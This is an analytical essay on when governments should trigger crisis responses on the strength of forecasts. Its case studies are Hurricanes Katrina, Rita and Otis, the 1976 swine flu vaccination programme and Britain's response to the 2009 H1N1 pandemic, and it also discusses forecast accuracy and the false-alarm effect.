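The auditors' findings concern preparation and don't show that any particular leader hesitated, but they do suggest that the old framework's flexibility was partly vagueness. The 2024 version, which followed from the 2023 review, lists the duties of each role and provides for regular exercises that test coordination and escalation in catastrophic crises. The auditors thought that building and maintaining the capability the new approach needs would take sustained effort. The current edition, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025), made only minor administrative changes, and its description of Tier 4 still reads as if the harm has already happened.

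The 2024 framework also requires a whole-of-government evaluation within 12 months of any significant crisis that prompted Tier 3 or Tier 4 coordination. This should help officials learn from large responses, including false activations at those tiers. But it doesn't automatically cover cases where officials considered Tier 4 and stayed at Tier 2, which would show whether they are setting the threshold for escalation too high. If one of these forecasts is followed by a catastrophe, evaluators will study it thoroughly but may have no record of the earlier ones that came to nothing.

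## Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Otis

In 2005 the United States had a plan for catastrophes that resembled the British and Australian rules. It set no numerical threshold and left activation to one named official. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans nine months after the government published the plan, and the official never activated it. Less than four weeks later, millions of people fled the Texas coast ahead of Hurricane Rita, and far more people died in the evacuation than in the storm. With Hurricane Otis, which hit Acapulco in 2023, the forecast itself was wrong. A day before landfall, forecasters expected winds about half as strong as those that arrived.

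### Declaring an emergency before landfall

Under the Stafford Act, the main American law on disaster relief, the president can declare an emergency or a major disaster. The Congressional Research Service explains that the two differ in timing. An emergency is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives and protect property, or to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". The president can therefore declare one while a hurricane is still at sea. A major disaster is an event that "causes damage of sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant federal aid, so that declaration normally follows the damage.

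The earlier declaration can pay for evacuations and for moving crews and supplies into place, but only the later one can pay for rebuilding roads and public buildings. Both require a request from the governor, who must first decide that the event exceeds the state's resources. The President can declare an emergency without a request only when the response is mainly a federal responsibility.

Before Katrina, presidents rarely issued emergency declarations ahead of a hurricane's landfall. *Federal Preparations*, a chapter of the Senate committee report on Katrina, identifies one precedent in the previous 15 years, when President Clinton issued four declarations ahead of Hurricane Floyd in 1999. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on the Saturday evening before Katrina's Monday landfall, and in Mississippi and Alabama on Sunday. In June 2006, the Federal Emergency Management Agency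 issued an interim policy with criteria for requesting declarations before landfall (FEMA, 2006). The policy limited aid to emergency protective measures, including direct help from federal crews, and planned for the federal government to pay 75% of the cost.

These declarations determine who pays and what federal agencies may do, but they don't require anyone to send help that a state hasn't requested.

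### From pull to push

In most American disasters, federal agencies send what a state requests, which emergency managers call a pull system. Another chapter of the Senate report, *Department of Homeland Security*, gives the reasons for this system. States have the power to order evacuations, commandeer resources and suspend laws. They and their local governments employ many first responders, and local officials know the area and answer to its voters. The system fails when a disaster disables the state government, because officials who have lost their phones, roads and staff can't work out what they need or request it.

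In a push system, federal agencies move people and supplies into a disaster area without waiting for a request. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee's report on Katrina, compares FEMA's responses to two hurricanes in 1992. Critics attacked FEMA for its slow deliveries after Hurricane Andrew in Florida. After Hurricane Iniki, FEMA sent supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai before local officials asked for them, and the response went better, even though the agency was improvising.

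The Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004) was an attempt to plan how to send federal help without waiting for requests. It was part of the National Response Plan, the federal plan for disasters, and covered any event that caused extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security or a designee could activate it. Activation would send medical teams, search and rescue teams, shelters and supplies in packages planned in advance. Each listed resource would go unless someone could credibly establish that the area didn't need it, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to hold help back. The planners assumed that nobody might have a reliable picture of the damage for 24 to 48 hours or longer, and that the response had to begin without one.

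Under the annex, crews and supplies would travel to a staging area near the scene and normally stay there until state or local commanders asked for them, though in extreme circumstances the government could suspend the usual procedures for requests. Federal agencies had to notify the state and coordinate with it, but couldn't let this delay the deployment. The annex therefore didn't put the federal government in charge of a state's response, although some governors later feared it did.

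Its wording on timing was inconsistent. The department described a federal response "in anticipation of or following" a catastrophic incident, which allows activation on a forecast. But the list of the department's own duties required it to establish that a catastrophic incident "has occurred" before implementing the annex. A draft supplement with the operational details would have resolved this, because it applied to an incident that "has resulted or will result" in mass casualties or a mass evacuation. The department had not finished the supplement when Katrina arrived.

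### The week of Katrina's landfall

The House and Senate committees reconstructed what the government knew and did from the Friday before landfall.

| Date, 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 26 August, noon | The head of the National Hurricane Center warns officials to expect something stronger than the Category 3 hurricane in the forecast |
| Friday, late evening | Katrina threatens New Orleans with catastrophic flooding, 56 hours before landfall |
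| Saturday 27 August | FEMA moves to its highest readiness level; the President declares an emergency in Louisiana |
| Sunday 28 August | Homeland security analysts report that severe flooding or levee breaches are likely |
| Monday 29 August | Katrina makes landfall in the morning; a FEMA official in New Orleans hears of a levee breach at about 11 a.m. |
| Tuesday 30 August | The White House considers the breach confirmed at about 6:30 a.m.; senior officials from across government convene |
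| Thursday 1 September | Buses and boats reach the area in large numbers |

The House committee wrote that, 56 hours before landfall, Katrina posed an "extremely high probability" threat of flooding 75% of New Orleans, possibly killing tens of thousands of people and forcing a million to evacuate. Those figures came largely from Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise in which FEMA and Louisiana simulated a major hurricane hitting the city and estimated 60,000 deaths. On Saturday morning, FEMA's briefing slides showed Katrina heading directly for New Orleans, with worse effects than in the exercise.

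The committee never put a number on "extremely high", and it was writing after the flood. On Sunday Max Mayfield, the head of the National Hurricane Center, said that no model could predict with any confidence whether water would come over the levees. But by the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of flooding was enough to justify activation. Sending buses, boats and medical teams towards a city that turned out not to need them would have cost perhaps millions of dollars, while a flood threatened a large part of New Orleans.

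The severity forecast correctly predicted the flood but overestimated the storm's strength and the death toll. Katrina was forecast to strike as a Category 4 or 5 hurricane but weakened to Category 3 before landfall. The levees still failed, and about 80% of the city flooded. Estimates of total deaths range from about 1,400 to more than 1,800, so the figure of 60,000 was over 30 times too high, probably in large part because most residents left before the storm. Activating the response would have been correct even with an error that large.

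On the Saturday before landfall, Janet Benini, a former White House official who had worked on the unfinished supplement, asked a FEMA deputy director by email whether there was any talk of implementing the catastrophic plan, since "with a Cat 4 heading directly into New Orleans this might be the time". He replied that he had heard none. Another FEMA official wrote to colleagues that if this was the New Orleans scenario, "we are already way behind". None of the senior homeland security officials whom Senate investigators interviewed could recall considering the annex before landfall.

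The Interagency Incident Management Group, a body of senior officials from the main federal agencies, also met late. Its job was to look several days ahead, while the people running the response could see little beyond the next 24 hours. White House staff pressed for a meeting over the weekend before landfall. The officials responsible for recommending one discussed it twice, decided that existing structures were strong enough, and put members on 90 minutes' notice. According to the House committee, the group convened roughly 36 hours after landfall. The Senate committee says it convened at 11:30 on Tuesday morning, closer to 30 hours after landfall.

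The delay most clearly affected plans to evacuate the flooded city. Nobody in the federal government had arranged buses before landfall. A FEMA official at the Superdome stadium made the first decision to get them on Tuesday, when he could see the water rising around him. FEMA's operational teams began planning the evacuation that evening. The House committee thought that if the interagency group had met over the weekend, it might have placed buses and boats just outside the region before the storm.

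Confirming the levee breach also took far too long. The FEMA official in New Orleans flew over the broken levee early on Monday evening and telephoned the agency's director, Michael Brown, but his written report reached the White House only after midnight. Officials there treated it as one man's observation, in part because an earlier report from the Army's engineers hadn't confirmed a breach. Ken Rapuano, a White House adviser, later said that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing, because rescue work was already under way and nobody could repair a levee overnight. He was right about the levee, but earlier confirmation would have mattered for the evacuation buses, because a breach meant that water would keep pouring in and everyone still in the city would have to leave.

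### The department's defence

Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, designated Katrina an "incident of national significance" on 30 August, but never activated the annex. His department's spokesman, Russ Knocke, defended the decision in Government Executive's *DHS failed to use catastrophe response plan in Katrina’s wake* (2005). He said the annex was meant for catastrophes that came without warning, when nobody had moved crews or supplies into place. For Katrina, he said, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had been on the scene "days in advance". Senate investigators found that Brown left for the Gulf Coast on Sunday afternoon, the day before landfall.

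Chertoff later described the annex as a plan for "no-notice or short-notice" incidents, in which the federal government had no chance to prepare with the state. Officials had prepared for Katrina. Brown had told his staff to keep the supply lines jammed full, and on Sunday he asked Colonel Jeff Smith, a senior Louisiana emergency official, whether the state had any unmet needs. Smith said no. Chertoff testified that he saw no reason to second-guess people with so much hurricane experience.

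The House committee answered that the text said only that a catastrophic incident "may occur with little or no warning", which doesn't exclude one that forecasters see coming. It accepted that the state had been content with the supplies, but said that what would have been adequate for an ordinary hurricane was clearly insufficient for this one. It also said that moving supplies closer to the coast wasn't a push, because they could still sit in a depot until someone asked for them. David Walker, the head of Congress's audit office, told the Senate committee that being less proactive about a known disaster "just defies common sense".

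The department had a better argument in the passage requiring it to establish that a catastrophe had occurred. On that reading, Chertoff couldn't have activated the annex on Saturday. But that wouldn't justify his failure to activate it in the days after Monday, when the levees had broken and the harm was plain. His own reading, that the annex applied only to surprises, fails because it would make the plan unavailable once someone forecast the disaster, so better forecasts would lead to weaker responses.

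Smith had reported no unmet needs before the storm, though he warned on the Sunday call that things would come up that the best planners hadn't thought of. Afterwards, he called the failure to recognise a catastrophe and implement the annex "the biggest single failure of the federal response". His experience shows why the pull system failed. The day before landfall, a state official can compare the supplies on their way with those of past hurricanes, but he can hardly list what he will need after losing a city.

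### What activation might have changed

James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security who helped write the national plan, believed that using the annex could have saved lives. Smith thought federal troops would have come days earlier. The Senate committee judged that activation before landfall could have led agencies to send some equipment and crews sooner and might have hurried the Defense Department, whose ships left Virginia two days after the storm. But it called these examples speculative and said the annex would not have solved every problem, since agencies had never trained in its use and the list of what each should send was still a draft.

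The interagency group might not have helped either. One witness called it the "bright idea brigade", and FEMA's representative said that, once activated, it hindered the response by meddling in operational details.

Federal staff responded inconsistently without activation, which is a stronger argument for it. In Mississippi, FEMA's coordinator Bill Carwile accepted search teams, water and ice from Florida before the paperwork existed, and told his Florida counterpart that he would sort it out later. In Louisiana, FEMA flew food to stranded people and hired more than 100 ambulances without a state request. On other occasions in Louisiana, FEMA staff heard state and local officials ask for help on conference calls but did nothing because they expected a written request to follow. All of them worked under the same rules and could see that the disaster was enormous, but they had no order telling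 them which procedure to follow. The House committee noted that staff without such an order hesitate to send aid unasked, for fear of duplicating work or taking supplies that another area needs.

No one had an explicit deadline to meet that weekend. The plan named the person who could activate it but didn't specify what forecast would require him to decide, and nobody had to record a reason for not activating it.

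### The law since Katrina

After Katrina, the government abolished the "incident of national significance" because it had set up a chain of command that people didn't recognise from ordinary disasters. It kept the annex but revised it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) still aimed for an accelerated, proactive national response, and its supplement was no longer a draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the revised annex allowed agencies to deploy before an imminent disaster, in anticipation of a request. Congress also defined "catastrophic incident" in law in 2006, and the Stafford Act now lets federal agencies help without a governor's request, under certain conditions, to save lives or prevent suffering.

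These changes dealt with Chertoff's reading of the plan but did less to settle when the annex should be activated. Some years after the reissue, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what criteria a secretary would use. Some reformers proposed a fourth kind of presidential declaration, for catastrophes, which would activate the annex automatically. Opponents replied that a special command structure would repeat the confusion of 2005, and that governors would ask for the new declaration whenever it brought more money. Even with the new declaration, someone would still have to judge when a storm qualified.

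In 2022 Congress required an enhanced catastrophic annex for each of the government's main operational plans. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex* requires a strategy to meet the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed together, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. These assumptions are far harsher than those of 2004, and they rule out any plan that depends on a governor's request. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no condition for activation, and it defined a catastrophic incident as one that "results in" extraordinary casualties or damage. It mentioned forecasts only indirectly, by asking for readiness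 alerts to the public when the threat is high.

FEMA's future has been in doubt since January 2025, when President Trump set up a council to review the agency after suggesting that the government might abolish it. The council approved its final report in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), the report recommends replacing the present system, in which FEMA inspects damage site by site and reimburses states for repairs, with lump-sum payments based on the hazard's characteristics and the number of people affected.

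Insurers call this kind of fixed trigger parametric. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) gives hurricane category, earthquake magnitude and rainfall as examples of what would determine the aid. Frank's *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid* (2026) describes an example from an earlier draft, in which a Category 3 hurricane strikes Florida, a model projects $300 million of damage, and the state receives at least half of that without having to prove its actual losses. Jamaica has insurance on similar terms, and Hurricane Melissa's winds in October 2025 were strong enough to trigger a full payment.

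Such a trigger removes the argument about whether a disaster is bad enough, but the payment can be far too high or too low because it depends on the weather rather than the loss. Anyone who judged Katrina by its wind category at landfall would have expected much less damage than the broken levees caused. A trigger based on flood depth would have done better, but FEMA would then need a separate measure for each type of disaster and perhaps, as one critic told Frank, for every river gauge in every state. The proposed payments would also arrive within 30 days after a declaration, so they would speed up rebuilding but do little for people awaiting rescue.

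Many of the proposals still need legislation, and the council wanted two or three years to phase them in. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) found general agreement that FEMA needs reform, but not on how to reform it. Alex Brown's *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (2026) reported that by September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, while states remained unsure what support they could count on.

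### Rita and the cost of an evacuation

Rita reached the Gulf of Mexico about three weeks after Katrina's landfall. On 21 September 2005 its winds rose to roughly 180 miles per hour, Category 5 strength, and forecasts showed it heading towards Houston and Galveston. Officials told people in low-lying areas to leave. Many others left too, after weeks of watching what had happened to those who stayed in New Orleans. Estimates of how many people left range from about 2.5 million to 3.7 million.

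The roads couldn't carry all the evacuees. Traffic backed up for many miles in extreme heat, and some families spent more than 20 hours in their cars. More than 100 people died in connection with the evacuation, from heat, illness and accidents, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas. The National Hurricane Center attributed seven American deaths directly to Rita.

Rita weakened to Category 3 and turned east before coming ashore at the border of Texas and Louisiana on 24 September. Houston escaped serious damage, so its evacuation was a deadly false activation. But evacuation was justified in Cameron Parish, on the Louisiana coast, where the sea destroyed whole communities and hardly anyone drowned because nearly everyone had left.

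The order to evacuate Houston was defensible even though the city stayed dry. Suppose that moving everyone would kill 100 people, and that it would save 5,000 if the hurricane struck the city at full strength. Evacuating would then save lives on average if the chance of such a strike was above 2%, and three days out it was surely higher. The size of the evacuation is harder to defend. People on high ground faced little danger from the sea, and by joining the traffic they slowed the escape of those who did. Evacuating only the flood zones would have saved most of the same lives and caused far fewer deaths. Planners easily overlook deaths caused by an evacuation because they expect it to cost money, although the 2011 evacuation around Fukushima had a similar toll among the old and sick.

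### Otis, a hurricane that forecasters missed

Officials knew that a powerful hurricane was coming before Katrina and Rita struck, but forecasters underestimated Otis. On the evening of 23 October 2023, a little over a day before landfall, Otis was a tropical storm off southern Mexico, and forecasters expected it to reach the coast with winds of around 70 miles per hour, near the minimum for a hurricane. Instead, its winds increased by more than 100 miles per hour in 24 hours, and it struck Acapulco just after midnight on 25 October as a Category 5 hurricane with winds of about 160 miles per hour.

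The force of wind on a wall rises with the square of its speed, so those winds pushed on the city's buildings about five times as hard as the forecast winds would have. They wrecked hotels and apartment blocks and cut off power and communications. About 50 people died, roughly 30 more went missing, and the damage was more than $10 billion.

Forecasters knew fairly well where Otis would go, but they had few measurements of the small storm as it crossed a poorly observed stretch of ocean. They learned its real strength from an aircraft only on the afternoon before landfall. Residents found out that a Category 5 hurricane was coming only hours before it arrived that night. A trigger tied to the severity forecast could not have helped the city a day ahead, even with a very low threshold for a major hurricane, unless forecasters had given that outcome some probability. A trigger for low-cost precautions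 whenever a tropical storm approached a large city over very warm water might have helped.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts every year for track (the position of the storm's centre) and intensity (its maximum sustained wind). In recent Atlantic seasons, its track forecasts have missed by around 30 to 40 nautical miles at one day, less than 100 at three days and less than 200 at five. Errors at one to three days have shrunk by about 70% since 1990, and a three-day forecast is now about as good as a one-day forecast was then.

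Intensity has been harder to forecast than track. Intensity errors barely changed between 1990 and about 2010, but have since fallen noticeably, to around 10 knots for one-day forecasts and 15 knots for three-day forecasts. Track depends largely on the winds that steer a storm over thousands of miles, which global models represent well. Intensity also depends on thunderstorms near the storm's centre and heat in the water beneath it, and these can change within hours.

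The average forecast error is also a poor guide to the error in a catastrophe. The one-day forecast for Otis was wrong by some 80 or 90 miles per hour, about seven times the usual error. A storm undergoes rapid intensification when its winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Official forecasters once hardly ever predicted this. They now predict a larger share of cases but still tend to underestimate the most extreme ones, which are the hurricanes that catastrophe plans are meant for.

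Machine-learned weather models changed track forecasting before intensity forecasting. Early versions produced good tracks, but their hurricanes were too weak because the models were trained on global records too coarse to show a storm's core. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a cyclone model also trained on observations of nearly 5,000 past storms, and forecasters at the National Hurricane Center consulted it that season. Its Atlantic tracks were more accurate than those of the leading physics-based models, and its intensity forecasts were competitive. When Melissa approached Jamaica that October, official forecasts gave several days' notice of a major hurricane, which Acapulco did not have before Otis.

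That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one season with 13 named storms. A model trained on past storms has few cases like Otis to learn from, and a lower average error doesn't show that it would have predicted one.

### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

More accurate track forecasts reduce unnecessary evacuations but don't eliminate them. If people start ignoring warnings after a few false alarms, each false activation does harm beyond the disruption it causes. The best evidence that people do this comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio where each one struck. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard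 deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

This is a correlation in casualty records, which don't show whether people ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people directly. Residents of counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the earlier result. But their impressions of how often warnings were false had little to do with the actual ratio and didn't predict whether they acted, so if false alarms make people complacent, it's apparently not because people keep track of them.

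Studies of hurricanes have found that false alarms have less effect on later decisions to evacuate. In 1996 officials ordered evacuations in coastal South Carolina for Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter surveyed residents afterwards for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that few gave the false alarm for Bertha as an important reason for their decision about whether to leave for Fran.

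The difference between the hazards may explain part of this. A tornado warning gives people minutes to decide, often with nothing to see, so they probably rely heavily on habit. Before a hurricane, they have days to watch the forecast, talk to neighbours and understand why the last storm missed. Two evacuations in one summer are also weak evidence of how people would respond after a dozen.

In an experiment described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to treat roads against ice, using forecasts with different rates of false alarms. Those who received more false alarms trusted and followed the advice less, but the effect was modest. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

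Officials also remember false activations, and may be more affected by them than the public is. When Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, Houston's leaders decided against a general evacuation and cited the deaths on the roads during Rita. The comparison was reasonable because Harvey threatened the whole region with flooding from rain, and a traffic jam is one of the worst places to be in such a flood. Rita would have been a much poorer guide if Harvey had threatened to bring a storm surge into Galveston Bay.

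## Pandemic declarations and influenza severity forecasts

Forecasters may need months to learn whether they judged a new disease's severity correctly, compared with days after landfall for a hurricane's strength. Governments usually have to decide about vaccines and school closures before they know how severe the disease is. In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against an influenza epidemic that never came. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed far fewer people in Britain than the government had prepared for. In January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) put off declaring an emergency over COVID-19 for a week, which critics have since called too long.

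### Estimating how deadly a new disease is

A basic forecast of an epidemic's death toll multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{deaths} = \text{population} \times \text{share infected} \times \text{share of infected people who die}$$

At the start, officials know only the first. Errors in the other two multiply, so if both estimates are three times too high, the forecast is nine times too high.

Epidemiologists measure the chance of dying from a disease in two ways that are easy to confuse. Infection fatality is the share of all infected people, including those who never feel ill, who die. Case fatality is the share of people counted as cases who die. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, note that investigators may count confirmed, probable or suspected infections as cases, so two countries can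 report different case fatality figures for the same disease.

Suppose doctors have detected 200 cases of a new infection and 10 of those people have died. The case fatality rate so far is 5%. But if doctors detect only one infection in fifty, 10,000 people have caught the disease, and the infection fatality rate is 0.1%. Early counts tend to overstate severity in this way because people with severe symptoms are the most likely to see a doctor and get tested.

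Argentina's early figures in 2009 were probably too high for this reason. In the first months of the H1N1 pandemic, Argentina reported more deaths than any country except the United States, which had over seven times as many people. In June, 18% of Argentina's hospitalised patients died. *Mortality, Severe Acute Respiratory Infection, and Influenza-Like Illness Associated with Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09* cites a later review that attributed the difference to how doctors sampled and reported the first severe patients. The true risk of dying in Argentina may have been similar to the risk elsewhere.

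The crude ratio can also be too low, because some of the 200 detected patients are still ill and will die later. Lipsitch and colleagues give an example in which doctors report deaths three weeks after the corresponding cases, while the epidemic doubles every two weeks. Deaths reported today then correspond to cases reported three weeks ago, when the epidemic was 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, times smaller, so the crude ratio is 2.8 times too low. With the same delay and growth rate, the 10 deaths among the 200 patients would eventually become about 28.

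| | Deaths so far (10) | Eventual deaths (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Among 200 detected cases | 5% | 14% |
| Among 10,000 infections | 0.1% | 0.28% |

The true infection fatality rate here is 0.28%, but an official who didn't know how many infections doctors had missed or how long patients took to die couldn't choose between these figures, the highest of which is 140 times the lowest. The two errors can also partly cancel, which makes a crude figure look more reliable than it is.

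The main source of error in early fatality estimates depends on the disease. Few people with SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, had symptoms mild enough to escape notice, so the delay between illness and death caused more error than missed cases did. WHO's early estimate of the case fatality rate was about 4%, and the final figure was close to 10%.

COVID-19 had many mild cases and a long delay between first symptoms and death. In *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020) estimated that this delay averaged 17.8 days. By 11 February 2020 China had recorded 1,023 deaths among 70,117 cases, or 1.5%. By 3 March it had recorded 2,946 deaths among 80,304 cases, or 3.7%. The percentage rose because new cases had slowed while earlier patients were still dying, not because the disease had become deadlier.

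Verity and colleagues estimated how many infections doctors had missed, using tests of foreign residents evacuated from Wuhan on six flights. These people were tested whether or not they were ill. The study put the infection fatality ratio in China at 0.66%, less than a fifth of the ratio on 3 March. Even after nearly 3,000 deaths, the uncertainty range was 0.39% to 1.33%.

Each correction needs information that takes time to collect. Investigators can limit their analysis to patients who have recovered or died, but early on there may be only a few dozen of them. Blood tests for antibodies can show how many people have been infected, but antibodies take weeks to develop. British ministers made most of the expensive decisions before they had such data. The data weren't available until September 2009, after the first wave of H1N1, according to Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*.

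### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with a respiratory infection. One young private left his sickbed for a night march and died on 4 February. Laboratories found a swine influenza virus in samples from him and several others, and later blood tests suggested that as many as 230 soldiers had caught it. About a dozen became seriously ill, but only the private died.

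Virologists thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had antibodies to it. The outbreak gave little evidence of how severe the virus was. One death among 230 infections suggests an infection fatality rate of 0.4%, but by the usual statistical test it is compatible with rates from about 0.01% to 2.4%, a range that includes both an unusually mild winter flu and a repeat of 1918.

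In March David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. On 24 March President Ford met a group of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. He announced the programme the same day and asked Congress for $135 million. Nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere but Fort Dix. Experts later recalled privately estimating the chance of a pandemic at between about 2% and 20%, but they didn't give the president a number.

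The vaccine makers' insurers refused to cover them, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, received the vaccine in less than three months. In November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Investigators eventually counted 532 cases among people who had recently had the vaccine, 32 of whom died. Some would have developed the syndrome anyway, but the vaccine appeared to cause roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

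Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the episode for the next administration in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They accepted that there were good reasons to prepare. Their main complaint was that officials had decided more in March than they needed to and had set no point at which to reconsider. Manufacturers had to start growing the virus in spring to have vaccine by autumn, but the decision to vaccinate people could have waited. The government could have made the vaccine, prepared clinics, and specified in advance what evidence it would require before using them. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, had raised the idea of stockpiling the vaccine, and Sabin came to favour it during the summer.

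Officials had a reasonable case against storing the vaccine until an epidemic began. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, but vaccinating a whole population takes months, and people need about two weeks after an injection to develop protection. Stored vaccine would have come too late for many people. Officials also dreaded having to explain any resulting deaths to the public.

That argument was strong in March but much weaker by October. Suppose vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic and caused about 30 deaths through side effects. Counting only lives, the break-even probability of a pandemic is 30 divided by 10,000, or 0.3%. Even the most sceptical expert's estimate was well above that in March, so preparing was sound. By October the Southern Hemisphere had had a winter without an outbreak, and the probability may have fallen close to the threshold or below it. Officials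 didn't yet know about the side effects, so they couldn't have done this calculation exactly, but a scheduled review would at least have made them ask whether seven months without spread had changed the odds, and whether to vaccinate the elderly and chronically ill first while everyone else waited.

### Britain and the 2009 pandemic

On 23 April 2009, laboratories confirmed cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. The top phases of WHO's six-phase influenza scale depended on where the virus was spreading. Phase 4 meant sustained outbreaks in a community, phase 5 meant spread in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant there were also outbreaks in a second region. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 within two days, and to phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June.

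None of these phases measured severity, so a virus no worse than seasonal flu would reach phase 6 by meeting the same criteria as one like the 1918 virus. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate when she announced phase 6, but governments had tied their plans to the phase, so her description didn't change which measures it triggered.

Phase 6 was a measure of spread, but in several European countries it activated contracts that governments had signed years earlier to guarantee themselves vaccine. Only a severe virus could justify that spending. Britain planned to buy 132 million doses, two for every resident, and put the plan into effect in June. According to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*, officials had committed to a contract with GlaxoSmithKline that had no break clause by the time they knew that the virus was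 milder than they had feared.

Officials had also prepared for a much deadlier disease. *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the British response, reports that the national plan's worst case was 750,000 additional deaths. In July the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, put the reasonable worst case for the new virus at 65,000 deaths, and the government later reduced that figure twice.

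| Date | Worst-case deaths, UK |
|---|---|
| Plan before the pandemic | 750,000 |
| July 2009 | 65,000 |
| September 2009 | 19,000 |
| October 2009 | 1,000 |
| Recorded deaths | 457 |

The July figure was a worst case in which 30% of the population, about 18.5 million people, would fall ill and 0.35% of them would die. Williams (2010) reported that about 800,000 people actually fell ill and 457 died, a case fatality of 0.06%. The worst case had about 23 times as many people falling ill and about six times the case fatality, so it implied roughly 140 times as many deaths as occurred.

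How to divide the difference is uncertain, because mild cases were difficult to count even afterwards. *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza* (Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis, 2009) investigated every reported death in England up to 8 November and put the case fatality rate at 26 per 100,000. The estimate had a wide range, from 11 to 66, mainly because estimates of the number of cases varied. Even the top of that range was less than a fifth of the rate behind the July figure. The rate also differed by age, ranging from 11 per 100,000 among children aged 5 to 14 to 980 among people aged 65 and over.

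A reasonable worst case is meant to exceed the likely outcome, so the gap isn't by itself evidence of a mistake. The government was less careful about how people would read the number. Newspapers put 65,000 deaths in their headlines. Hine found that ministers had given great weight to early projections, even though these relied on unreliable counts of cases and deaths in Mexico. She didn't propose a better figure than 750,000 for the national plan, but she recommended that the government's Chief Scientific Adviser convene a group to review how planners calculate such scenarios.

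She judged the response "proportionate and effective". It cost £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million went on preparations such as vaccine agreements, antiviral drugs and masks. The cost-loss rule broadly supports her judgement. If the response would have prevented a third of 65,000 deaths, and the government valued each life saved at £1.5 million, the avoidable loss would have been about £32 billion. Spending £1.2 billion would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above 4%. It was reasonable to believe this in June 2009, when there was no reliable estimate of how many people the virus infected.

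The missing break clause is harder to defend. It meant that, as in 1976, early action began without a plan for stopping it. If ministers thought there was a 70% chance that the virus would prove mild by autumn, and cancelling part of the order would then save £300 million, the right to cancel was worth up to £210 million. The government did negotiate a smaller order in 2010, but it had to do so after the vaccine was no longer needed.

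### The charge of overreaction

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, accused WHO, the European Union and national governments of overreacting. In its resolution, it complained of wasted public money, distorted health priorities and unjustified fear. It also criticised WHO's secrecy, since WHO had not named the experts who advised it on the emergency. Some members suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. They were also suspicious because, just before the declaration, WHO had removed wording from its website that described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

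WHO had meanwhile asked a committee of outside experts to review how well the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks and WHO declares emergencies, had worked. Fineberg, who had co-written the criticism of the 1976 programme, chaired the committee. Its 2011 report found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, and argued that critics should judge those decisions by what officials knew at the time. The report also accepted complaints that WHO had described pandemics inconsistently, made its pandemic phases needlessly complicated, lacked a way to measure severity, and fed suspicion by its secrecy about the advisers.

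The committee's reply defends the June 2009 declaration better than it defends what followed. By the autumn officials knew much more, and Britain had cut its worst-case estimate by 98%, yet countries with inflexible contracts were still receiving vaccine. The pandemic was also more harmful than the word "overreaction" implies. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that about 284,000 people had died in the first year, many of them young.

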